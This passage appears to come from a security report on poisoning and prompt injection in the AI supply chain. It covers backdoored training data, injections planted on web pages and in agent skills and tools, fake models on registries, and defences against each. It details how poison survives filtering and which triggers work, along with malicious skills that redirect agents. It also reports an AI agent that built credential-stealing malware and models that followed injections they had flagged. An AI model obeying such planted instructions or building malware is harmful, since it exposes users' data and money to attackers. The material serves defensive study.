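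### From a few documents to a working attack

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in a model, but they put the documents directly into the training data. This skipped the steps at which a real attack could fail, and they say that they demonstrated no complete attack. They didn't claim that anyone who publishes 250 documents can put a backdoor in a model, although news of the study led people to infer it.

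Poisoned data works only if someone trains on it. Most new uploads to a registry attract few downloads, and an attacker who posts on the web can't choose which pages a crawler visits.

**Extraction and filtering.** Before training on web pages, developers extract the main text and discard pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or seem badly written. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison would survive this process if an attacker posted it in public website comments. They replaced existing comments with planted ones in their own copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and ran the pages through the filters for the Dolma 3 dataset.

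| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left, from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Overall, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries would end up in the training set. Getting 250 pages in would therefore take around 190,000 attempts, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. They consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have no comment section, so only about 6,300 comments would need to appear and stay up until the next crawl.

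The filters removed most of the pages for reasons other than the poison. They passed 5.5% of pages with the planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. The filters judge a whole page, so a planted comment on a well-written page usually gets through with it.

The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. It doesn't account for moderators or spam blockers, since the team posted nothing on live websites, and it covers only one developer's filters. The figure of 250 may also be too low for this kind of attack, because it comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words.

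Developers also remove duplicate documents, which should hinder an attacker who posts the same text many times. This made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test because their tool compared whole pages, so it did not catch the same comment on different pages. Deduplication would work better against a published dataset in which the attacker had copied one row 250 times.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the kind of gibberish used in the 250-document study, because gibberish has no meaning to carry over, but about two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose survived. The attack in the 250-document study, which has the best-known result, is therefore one of the easier ones to stop.

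After a model has learned from web text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this training. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

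The two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on this point. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points before any further training, but by only 2.6 points after instruction training. In this experiment, smaller models kept more of the bias.

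Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent run a harmful command when it met a trigger. The researchers poisoned only the web text, then put each model through three stages of clean training. They counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

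When the trigger was ordinary text that would occur naturally on the target's machines, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% with the largest model. The models almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

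The trigger probably explains the difference between the two studies. Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger, so it had to change the model's general opinion of well-known companies, which appear in plenty of other text. Hu and colleagues' poison affected only inputs containing its trigger, and the later training contained nothing to correct it. If this explanation is right, instruction training offers some protection against propaganda but much less against backdoors. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

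Anthropic describes the backdoors in the 250-document study as simple ones that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish output is a convenient test because researchers can measure it without further training, but an attacker would gain little from it beyond making a product unreliable.

More useful behaviour seems to need more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues got their high success rates by poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier study, so a smaller volume of text doesn't explain the weak result. However, that result comes from a single training run with the rare trigger, and the team didn't try the stronger trigger at such low levels.

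Neither team repeated the original experiment, so only one study supports the exact figure of 250. There is more evidence that a very small share of poisoned data can be enough. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that larger models are no harder to poison, at least within the sizes they trained.

### Fine-tuning datasets are the more direct route

A dataset published for fine-tuning avoids several of these obstacles, most of which apply to web text. The attacker writes the rows in their final form, so they don't have to be extracted from a web page. Engineers may do little filtering because they chose the dataset for its quality. Fine-tuning is often the last training stage before release, in which case no later training will weaken the backdoor.

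For a company like Pellworth, one downloaded dataset is therefore a more realistic danger than 250 comments scattered across the web. The attacker's main problem is getting the company to choose that dataset. The company has an advantage over the developer of a large model because its staff could read a good part of the dataset's 20,000 rows.

### What filters can and can't catch

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset, a filter has to remove nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into a collection. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 1,000, four times the number that worked in the 2025 study. It would have to remove 99% to leave 100, the number that failed in that study.

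Filters work best against poison that looks strange, such as random characters or a made-up conversation in the middle of an article. Hu and colleagues compared poison written as sample conversations with poison that stated the false rule in ordinary prose. The ordinary prose was harder to filter and also worked better, reaching 92.7% in the largest model against 3.2% for the conversations. They also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who planted a backdoor without including the trigger anywhere in the training text, so a search for suspicious phrases would have found nothing.

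Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from the rest of a page, for example by removing them before training or filtering them separately. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and be more suspicious of text that visitors have recently added. These measures would make comments less useful to attackers, but they wouldn't help against someone who owns the website.

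Since no filter is likely to catch everything, Hu and colleagues recommend also checking what an agent does, for instance by requiring a person's approval before it runs a risky command. Such checks work whatever the trigger is, but they're less useful for Pellworth's assistant, whose harmful output would be a sentence about dog food rather than a command.

### Real incidents and the "Demonstrated" label

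MITRE labels the publishing of poisoned datasets (T0115.000) as Demonstrated. It gives the stronger label, Realized, to Training Data Poisoning (T0020) and to supply chain compromise through data (T0010.002). The labels can differ because each technique covers a different step, and attackers can poison training data without publishing a dataset.

MITRE's catalogue includes two real incidents of bad training data, but in neither did anyone offer a dataset for others to download. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse by sending it abusive messages. In the other incident, someone uploaded ransomware to a virus-sharing site that security companies learn from. MITRE does file the expired-domain study under T0115.000, but that was a researchers' exercise.

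Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks of the kind they had described by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in the smaller dataset, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but about 180 million of its images had changed in some way, and they could inspect only a sample of the affected domains by hand.

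The nine hostile loading scripts are the closest thing to a real case on a registry, but they don't justify changing the label because they attacked the computer, not the model. One confirmed case of someone publishing poisoned rows for others to train on would justify changing it.

The lack of such a case isn't reassuring, because nobody has searched thoroughly enough. Carlini and colleagues covered two image datasets, and their method couldn't have detected a new dataset that was poisoned from the start. None of the studies described here checked the rows of the million or so datasets on Hugging Face for poisoned data.

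A poisoned dataset is at least easier to investigate than backdoored weights, because people can read and search rows of text. If a clinic complained about the dog food, Pellworth's engineer could search her training data for the food's name and find all 250 rows in seconds. But she would need to have kept the exact copy she trained on and a record of its source, since the publisher may have changed or deleted the original by then.

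## Prompt injections planted on web pages, in repositories and in agent tools

An attacker who poisons a dataset has to wait for someone to train a model on it, but a prompt injection can work without any training. The attacker leaves an instruction where an AI system will read it, and the system may act on it within seconds.

Google (2025) distinguishes direct injections, which an attacker types into a prompt, from indirect ones, which are placed in outside material such as emails, documents and calendar invitations. Only indirect injections involve staging, because the attacker prepares them in advance and waits for an AI system to read them.

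### Why a model acts on text it was only meant to read

When a vet asks Pellworth's assistant about a drug recall, any web page the assistant opens goes into the same text as Pellworth's standing instructions and the vet's question. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications mix developers' instructions with outside material in this way, without a reliable means of separating the two.

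Software can put markers around a web page to label it as reference material, but the model only learned in training to treat marked text differently, and no program enforces the distinction. A language model processes instructions and data through the same calculation, whereas a database can handle a customer's name purely as data, whatever characters it contains.

Ignoring every command in outside text wouldn't work either. A vet may want the assistant to follow the dosing steps on a manufacturer's page, and engineers ask coding agents to follow the set-up steps in a project's documentation. Whether a command is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model may not be able to work out either from the text.

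The possible harm depends on what the agent can do. An assistant without tools can only give a bad answer, but one that can send email could forward a client's records. MITRE also describes injections that get an assistant to save an instruction in its memory, the notes that some assistants keep between conversations. The instruction can then affect later conversations, even if the original page is gone.

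### Where attackers leave instructions

The simplest place to plant a prompt injection is a web page the attacker owns. The attacker can change the page at any time and can show one version to AI agents and another to everyone else. The hard part is getting an agent to visit. For assistants that search a collection of documents, one approach MITRE describes is to write a document that will come up for one particular question.

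Coding agents, which write and run programs for a developer, are the likely readers of prompt injections in code repositories. An agent often starts with the README file, which describes the project, and may also read the issues, which outsiders can usually post. Many repositories now include a rule file with instructions for coding agents, such as which tests to run. A hostile command in a rule file needs little disguise, because agents are supposed to obey the file. But the attacker must own the repository or get its owner to accept a change to put a command there.

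Attackers can also publish agent tools. The model reads a tool's description to decide when to use it, so an attacker can put an instruction there. A skill consists mostly of instructions, kept in a file called SKILL.md and often accompanied by scripts. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes a skill as content that an agent is expected to trust and follow. *SkillGate* (2026) adds that a skill stays loaded, whereas text from a web page is temporary input.

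### Four routes in ATLAS

ATLAS separates the routes by what the attacker controls. Two of the examples below are real and two are invented.

| ATLAS technique | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drive-by compromise (T0078) | A web page that the agent visits | The researcher's page that Bing Chat read |
| Infiltration through a public-facing application (T0093) | A message sent through a channel that the victim has opened to the public | Invented: a stranger sends Pellworth a support request containing an instruction, and the agent that sorts requests reads it |
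| Poisoned data behind an honest tool (T0099) | The data that the tool fetches | Invented: Pellworth's coding agent uses an honest tool to read GitHub issues, and a stranger has planted an instruction in one |
| Poisoned tool (T0110) | The tool itself | postmark-mcp, a tool that secretly copied emails to its developer |

The support request is only loosely an example of staging. The attacker wrote it in advance, but it is stored in Pellworth's own systems, where nobody else can come across it.

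An investigator could easily confuse poisoned data with a poisoned tool, because in both cases the agent misbehaves after using a tool. The two need different fixes. Uninstalling a harmless tool that fetched a malicious GitHub issue leaves the issue up for the next agent to read, and deleting an issue doesn't remove a malicious tool.

MITRE labels drive-by compromise as only Demonstrated. That is consistent with the surveys described below, which found many instructions on live web pages but did not identify anyone harmed by them.

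### postmark-mcp

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. An MCP server is a program that offers functions to AI agents in a standard form. Postmark, an email delivery company, published the code for one on GitHub so that agents could send email through its service. Somebody else then published a copy on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, under the name postmark-mcp.

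The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, found nothing wrong with versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at a domain he appeared to own. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports that the server was described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

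*Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (ThaiCERT, 2025) dates the developer's first upload of the package to 15 September, two days before the hostile version. If that is right, he published all the clean versions within two days, and the package had little time to earn anyone's trust. These dates don't support Koi's presentation of the case as a warning about tools that work as intended for months and then turn hostile.

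The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork, and it counts each download as a separate organisation, although automated builds often download the same package repeatedly.

Postmark said that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not yet put its own server on npm, according to The Stack. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies people had already installed would have kept forwarding email.

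The case fits MITRE's rug pull technique (T0109) well, because the malicious code arrived in an update. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided it. The developer also did not need to deceive a language model, because when the agent called the tool to send an email, the tool added a recipient that was hidden from the agent.

### The skills on OpenClaw's hub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Its users download skills from a site called ClawHub. When attackers began to target ClawHub, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

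Oren Yomtov of Koi checked all 2,857 skills on the site with help from his own OpenClaw assistant and reported 341 as malicious. *ClawHavoc*, by another security company, Antiy, dates the discovery to 1 February 2026. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. About a third posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others as YouTube summarisers, trading bots or software updaters.

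Most of the skills had professional-looking documentation that listed malware as a prerequisite for the user to install. On Windows, the malware was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Koi found six malicious skills outside the main campaign. Three also relied on a fake program that users had to install. Two had working code for searching a prediction market, but running a search also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The last posed as a weather tool and sent out the file where the agent kept its access keys.

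Later counts vary widely:

| Source | Malicious skills | Share of the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | 12% of 2,857 |
| Antiy, by 5 February 2026 | At least 1,184 | Roughly 20%, according to *SkillGate* |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | 824 | Under 8% of more than 10,700 |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) | 76, all confirmed by hand | Not a full count, because the team did not review every flagged skill |

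Some of the variation probably comes from repeated uploads. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that Antiy traced its 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* counts a skill again when someone republishes it under a new name. The totals are therefore poor evidence of how many attackers were active, and they don't show how many people installed a malicious skill.

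ClawHub responded by adding automated screening, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that were still available between February and May 2026. One account had published two of them on 17 May, again using a fake required program, this time to deliver newer malware. ClawHub's screening had passed one and given no verdict on the other. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

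### Malware, dishonest tools and hostile instructions

*MalSkillBench* (2026) sorted 703 malicious skills from ClawHub by what they did and classed 609 (86.6%) as malware delivery, so the ClawHub figures are not evidence of hundreds of prompt injections. The study concludes that most of the sample was familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting, and that a few large campaigns produced much of it.

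*SoK* (2026), however, reports that 91% of malicious skills included a prompt injection. The two figures could both be right, because *MalSkillBench* sorted skills by the harm they caused, while the 91% refers to the text they contained. A fake installation step, for example, can deliver malware, but it's also a written instruction that an agent might carry out without asking.

A defender needs to know whether the harm comes from a program or from the text:

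| Hostile tool | What causes the harm | Must the model obey a hostile instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc skills | A separate malicious program | Only if the agent does the installation itself |
| postmark-mcp | A line in the tool's own code | No |
| money-radar | Instructions to recommend the publisher's paid links | Yes |
| letssendit | Instructions to pay cryptocurrency into a shared scheme | Yes |

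Unit 42 found the last two on ClawHub. The money-radar skill posed as a financial adviser. It made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and always use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so pinning the skill to one version would not have stopped its advice from changing.

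The letssendit skill directed agents to send cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. The operator could buy first at the lowest price, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 describes how the scheme worked but doesn't report how much anyone lost.

*MalSkillBench* also describes two skills that redefined the agent's purpose so that it would treat spreading the skill and collecting other people's prompts as part of its job. Malware scanners are badly suited to catching such skills because the harmful part is ordinary prose, but such skills are a small minority of the malicious ones found so far. Under MITRE's rule for tools that only deliver conventional malware, most of the ClawHavoc skills would count as malicious packages, not as poisoned tools.

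### Injections found on live web pages

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count of injections on the open web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected machines. The search produced 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so reviewers checked the matches in groups or one at a time and confirmed 15,387.

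Confirmed injections appeared on 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl data, or about 8 in every million. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because one operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages. Site operators placed 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material supplied by other people, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and similar posts.

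The researchers grouped all 15,387 by apparent purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the groups overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
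| Steal information | 13 |

Many of these people were not attackers in the usual sense. A site owner who tries to repel an AI company's crawler uses the same method as a thief, but does so to protect their own pages. The injections that would worry Pellworth most were rare. Besides the 13 attempts at theft, 157 injections tried to make a system run a destructive command.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, either because browsers don't display that part of the page or because the page's author had styled the text to hide it. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

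The search could find only known phrasings, nearly all of them in English, and would have missed a page that shows its instruction only to certain AI agents. A careful attacker would avoid stock phrases, so the count probably leaves out the most dangerous cases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes hidden instructions that criminals placed on real websites to commit fraud.

Google also searched Common Crawl, using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people reviewed them. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the absolute increase is unknown.

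### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 at random, each with different wording, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the page's HTML, the full response from the server, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser would show it. The researchers checked the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

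| Models | Trials | Obeyed | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed commercial models | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

The small models clearly did worst. The other three groups are too close to rank, since each obeyed only a handful of times.

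A low success rate can still matter if many agents read the page. If each reading has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 readings is 1 − (1 − 0.006)^500, or about 95%. This assumes that the readings are independent and that every injection is equally effective, but in practice some injections will never work and a few will work often.

These rates are for average injections from the web, most of which follow a few crude templates, so they don't predict how a model would respond to an injection refined against it. The models were also only asked to write a summary, so the study didn't measure how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action. *SkillGate* cites work by Schmotz and colleagues that found coding agents broadly susceptible to hostile skill files. This is plausible because an agent has more reason to follow a skill than a sentence on a web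 page.

### Defences at the point of reading

Developers can help models separate data from instructions by training them to give less weight to outside text, or by passing them that text in a form that shows where it came from. The summary experiment gives some idea of how much structure helps. Models obeyed 3.9% of injections in plain text, which had lost all signs that the instruction was hidden on the original page, and 1.1% in the structured snapshot.

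The equally low or lower rates for HTML (1.1%) and the full server response (0.2%) are a misleading measure of resistance to the injection. More than a fifth of those trials ended in errors, mainly because the input was too long for some models.

Instructing a model to watch for injections isn't enough to stop them. In six trials, a model identified the hostile instruction and followed it anyway, for example by warning about the page and then producing the output the injection specified.

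A stricter design uses two models. One plans the work from the user's request alone. The other reads the web page but has no tools, and can return only a limited kind of answer, such as a date. An injection could still make the date wrong, but it couldn't add a new action. The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads, and that ability is often the reason for using an agent.

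Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Khodayari and colleagues note that published defences work in controlled tests, but that it's unclear how well they would handle long, messy pages on the real web.

**Limiting permissions.** A developer can restrict what a model is able to do in case it obeys a hostile instruction. Pellworth could give web access to one agent and clients' records to another, so that the agent reading a hostile page has no client records to leak. This protects against injections with any wording, including new ones.

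Limiting a tool's permissions works less well when the tool needs the same permission to do its job and to cause harm. postmark-mcp needed permission to send email, and it used that permission to steal data. A separate mail filter that blocked unknown recipients could have stopped it, because the extra address was visible in the outgoing message. Such a filter would not help against money-radar, which caused harm through its advice. Unit 42 also notes that OpenClaw did not isolate skills from the agent, so every installed skill could use everything the agent could access.

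An agent can ask a person for approval before it does something risky, such as deleting files or making a payment. This works only if the person sees what will really happen and can judge it. An approval screen for postmark-mcp would have shown the email as the agent wrote it, without the extra recipient that the tool added afterwards. In ClawHavoc, the attackers aimed their false instructions at people as well as agents, so a user who believed the documentation would have approved the installation.

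Frequent requests weaken approval, since people who confirm dozens of harmless actions a day are likely to stop reading the requests. Khodayari and colleagues tested models without a person in the loop, so their results don't show how many attacks approval would stop. Approval would do little for Pellworth's clinics, where the harm would again come from a false answer rather than an action.

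## How a hostile artifact gets chosen

The people who installed the ClawHavoc skills and postmark-mcp chose them from registries that offered alternatives. Most uploads are rarely chosen, and few models on Hugging Face get even 200 downloads. An attacker therefore has to give people, or the software acting for them, a reason to pick the hostile artifact. The five main ways to do this each create a different false belief.

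| Route | What the user wrongly believes | Closest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a known name | This comes from a publisher I trust | Impersonation (T0073), Masquerading (T0074) |
| Inflated popularity | Many people have used this without trouble | AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111) |
| A reclaimed name | The name still belongs to its old owner | Masquerading (T0074) |
| A name that a language model invented | The package my assistant recommended is a real, established one | Discover LLM Hallucinations (T0062), Publish Hallucinated Entities (T0060) |
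| An honest version followed by a hostile update | The new version is as safe as the one I checked | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109) |

### Imitation of a known name

The narrowest kind of imitation is typosquatting, which means registering a likely misspelling of a trusted name. The PoisonGPT researchers did this by dropping a letter from EleutherAI's name.

Misspellings mainly catch people who type names by hand. Attackers can also spell the name correctly and add something to it. OSV's *MAL-2026-6489* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, describes extra-huggingface, a Python package that posed as part of Hugging Face's software but contained a program for controlling the user's computer remotely.

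In November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a fake model whose files stole login details, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Strangers often publish tuned versions of Meta's Llama models, so neither the name nor the unknown account would have looked odd. JFrog found that an AI agent had built the malware and leaked its own keys by running it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

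An attacker can also copy a whole project. *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Netskope, a security company, found copies of well-known AI repositories on GitHub that still listed the original contributor. The front page looked authentic because nearly all of its content was genuine, but the attackers had put malware in a subfolder or changed the links in the installation instructions.

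A malicious copy may still work. In a campaign called TrojanPony, attackers published "enhanced" versions of popular agent skills that kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), citing the security company AIR Security, reports that 413 forks of the malicious skills were still online on 26 November. Some of the people who made those forks may have spread the malware without knowing it.

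An imitation can attract users without fake popularity. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes GitHub projects that posed as desktop apps for GPT-6 Astra and other models. The security company Check Point found no artificial stars or forks on them, but they appeared near the top of Google's results. Check Point thinks the attackers probably chose titles, descriptions and web addresses to rank well in those results. Someone who arrives from a search engine may never compare the project with others on GitHub.

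### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

The best-documented fake model imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and had inflated popularity. OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find and remove personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its full name on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. Only the combination of owner and model name has to be unique, so anyone can publish a "privacy-filter" under their own account.

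On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) calls the repository's name typosquatting, although the attacker hadn't misspelled anything. The owner name, Open-OSS, sounded plausible for an open release and resembled gpt-oss, the name of OpenAI's open models.

The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to the real technical document. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary loader. On Windows it also fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

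In under 18 hours, the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The trending list would have shown it to people who weren't looking for Privacy Filter. The figures also made it look as though thousands of users had already tried the model.

HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its strongest evidence is the names of the accounts that liked the repository:

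| Pattern of the account name | Accounts |
|---|---|
| First name, last name and digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and digits | 153 |
| Anything else | 10 |

Two patterns account for 98.5% of the likes. People choose much more varied usernames, so a program probably created most of these accounts.

The evidence that the downloads were faked is less direct. They averaged about 226 a minute, which is very fast for a repository from an unknown publisher, and someone who faked the likes had the same reason to fake the downloads. But HiddenLayer did not publish where the downloads came from, so the share of real ones is unknown.

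Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repositories under that name, all uploaded on 24 April and named after sought-after models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6. They contained a nearly identical loader, which fetched its commands from the same web address. The attacker had therefore probably been publishing hostile repositories for almost two weeks before one reached the top of the trending list. HiddenLayer also found that the campaign shared a server with an earlier one on npm, but says only that the two may be linked.

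HiddenLayer first published its warning while the repository was still online. Hugging Face's security team then confirmed that the repository broke the site's rules and removed it.

### Why the download counter doesn't give the number of victims

As with the "uncensored" models, the figure of 244,000 counts requests for certain files in the repository, not people, according to Hugging Face's documentation. A program that keeps requesting the same file can therefore add thousands to the count.

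Most real downloads wouldn't necessarily have led to an infection either. The victim had to use Windows and run the script, and the malware then had to work. On a Mac or Linux machine, the hidden command failed silently. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate the number of victims, but Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* counts the downloads as more than 240,000 computers.

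Another campaign shows how misleading a download count can be. Attackers offered fake trading and gambling tools on SourceForge, a software-sharing site, where the counter passed 44,000 downloads. About 37,460 of those (85%) appeared to come from Android devices, although the tools ran only on Windows and macOS, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026). That leaves about 6,500 that could have come from people able to run the software, and some of those may also have been fake. Check Point suggests that the attackers used a large collection of Android devices to raise the count.

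A download counter can also be too low because it leaves out copies people get elsewhere, such as the TrojanPony forks or the malicious model that Cornelißen found in Ollama's library after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

### Bought stars and borrowed reputations

Popularity on GitHub is usually judged by stars, which any user can give to a repository. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, built a tool to find unusual starring patterns in the site's records from 2019 to 2024. They found that fake stars increased sharply in 2024 and mostly promoted short-lived repositories that spread malware or phishing. Many of the other fake stars promoted AI projects whose owners may only have wanted attention, so fake stars alone don't show that a repository is dangerous.

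The researchers also found that fake stars attracted real interest for less than two months, which is long enough for an attacker whose repository will be gone within days.

MITRE's definition of *AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation* only partly fits these cases. It describes attackers who use established accounts, publish legitimate projects and gain "real adoption signals" such as downloads and stars. The fake Privacy Filter had a new reputation built from accounts that were probably fake. It still fits the technique's general purpose, which is to make a component look legitimate so that people adopt it. But a defender who reads the definition literally might look only for attackers who build a reputation over time and miss cases like this one.

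Attackers can also make a malicious project look trustworthy by involving an honest developer with a real track record. Netskope found a malicious GitHub project that claimed to offer a container version of the AI agent OpenClaw. One listed contributor, whose own repository had 568 stars, had written working code for the project after being invited to collaborate. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub-hosted malware campaign uses split payload to evade detection* (2026), Netskope thinks this developer may have acted in good faith. Throwaway accounts then added stars and forks to the project.

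Security ratings can also be faked or wrong. In the campaign with the fake gambling tools, some files had false favourable votes and comments on VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files. One TrojanPony skill was still listed on the site skills.sh on 26 November with passes from three separate scans, which were apparently genuine but wrong.

### JFrog's campaign of fake game cheats

At the end of November 2026, JFrog uncovered a much larger operation in which 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories, all promoting game cheats, bots or similar tools. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026) gives the fullest account of JFrog's findings.

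The repositories belonged to 1,557 GitHub accounts registered in mid-November. These accounts gave one another's repositories about 340,000 stars, or 218 per repository. Each account had to star only about one in seven of the network's repositories to reach that total, so nobody needed to buy stars from outside.

Most of the repositories went online between the evening of Sunday 29 November and the following morning, about one every 30 seconds. GitHub had already removed an earlier wave of around 500. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog thinks the attackers expected each wave to last only a couple of days and prepared the next one in the meantime.

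JFrog followed one of the fake tools, a supposed program for the game Roblox. The tool's Space led to a GitHub repository, which led to an outside page made to look like a verified download. Visitors could paste a command into Windows or download an installer. The installer contained malware that collected browser passwords and login sessions for Roblox and the game shop Steam. JFrog didn't recover the program that the pasted command would have fetched, and it didn't observe an infection on a victim's computer.

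The download page showed a file hash and a clean antivirus result. The hash was correct, but it only confirmed that visitors had received the file the attackers intended. JFrog found no scan to support the antivirus result.

There is no count of victims. JFrog's figures cover pages and repositories, many of which may have had no visitors. JFrog reported the network to Hugging Face and GitHub. TechRadar says Hugging Face disabled the Spaces while GitHub was still investigating.

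The attackers targeted game players, not people building AI systems, and the files were ordinary malware. Like the TrustBastion case, this campaign belongs under ATT&CK and shouldn't count as an attack on AI systems. It is still useful evidence about AI registries because anyone publishing a hostile model could use the same features.

One reason people choose a hostile artifact is the reputation of the site that hosts it. Hugging Face Spaces normally run AI applications, but they can also display ordinary web pages, which gives any page an address on a well-known AI site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that Aikido Security found 42 phishing pages among the Spaces in October 2026, 23 of which had been online for more than a year. Visitors who trust a page because Hugging Face hosts it are assuming that the page was checked,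 which may not be true.

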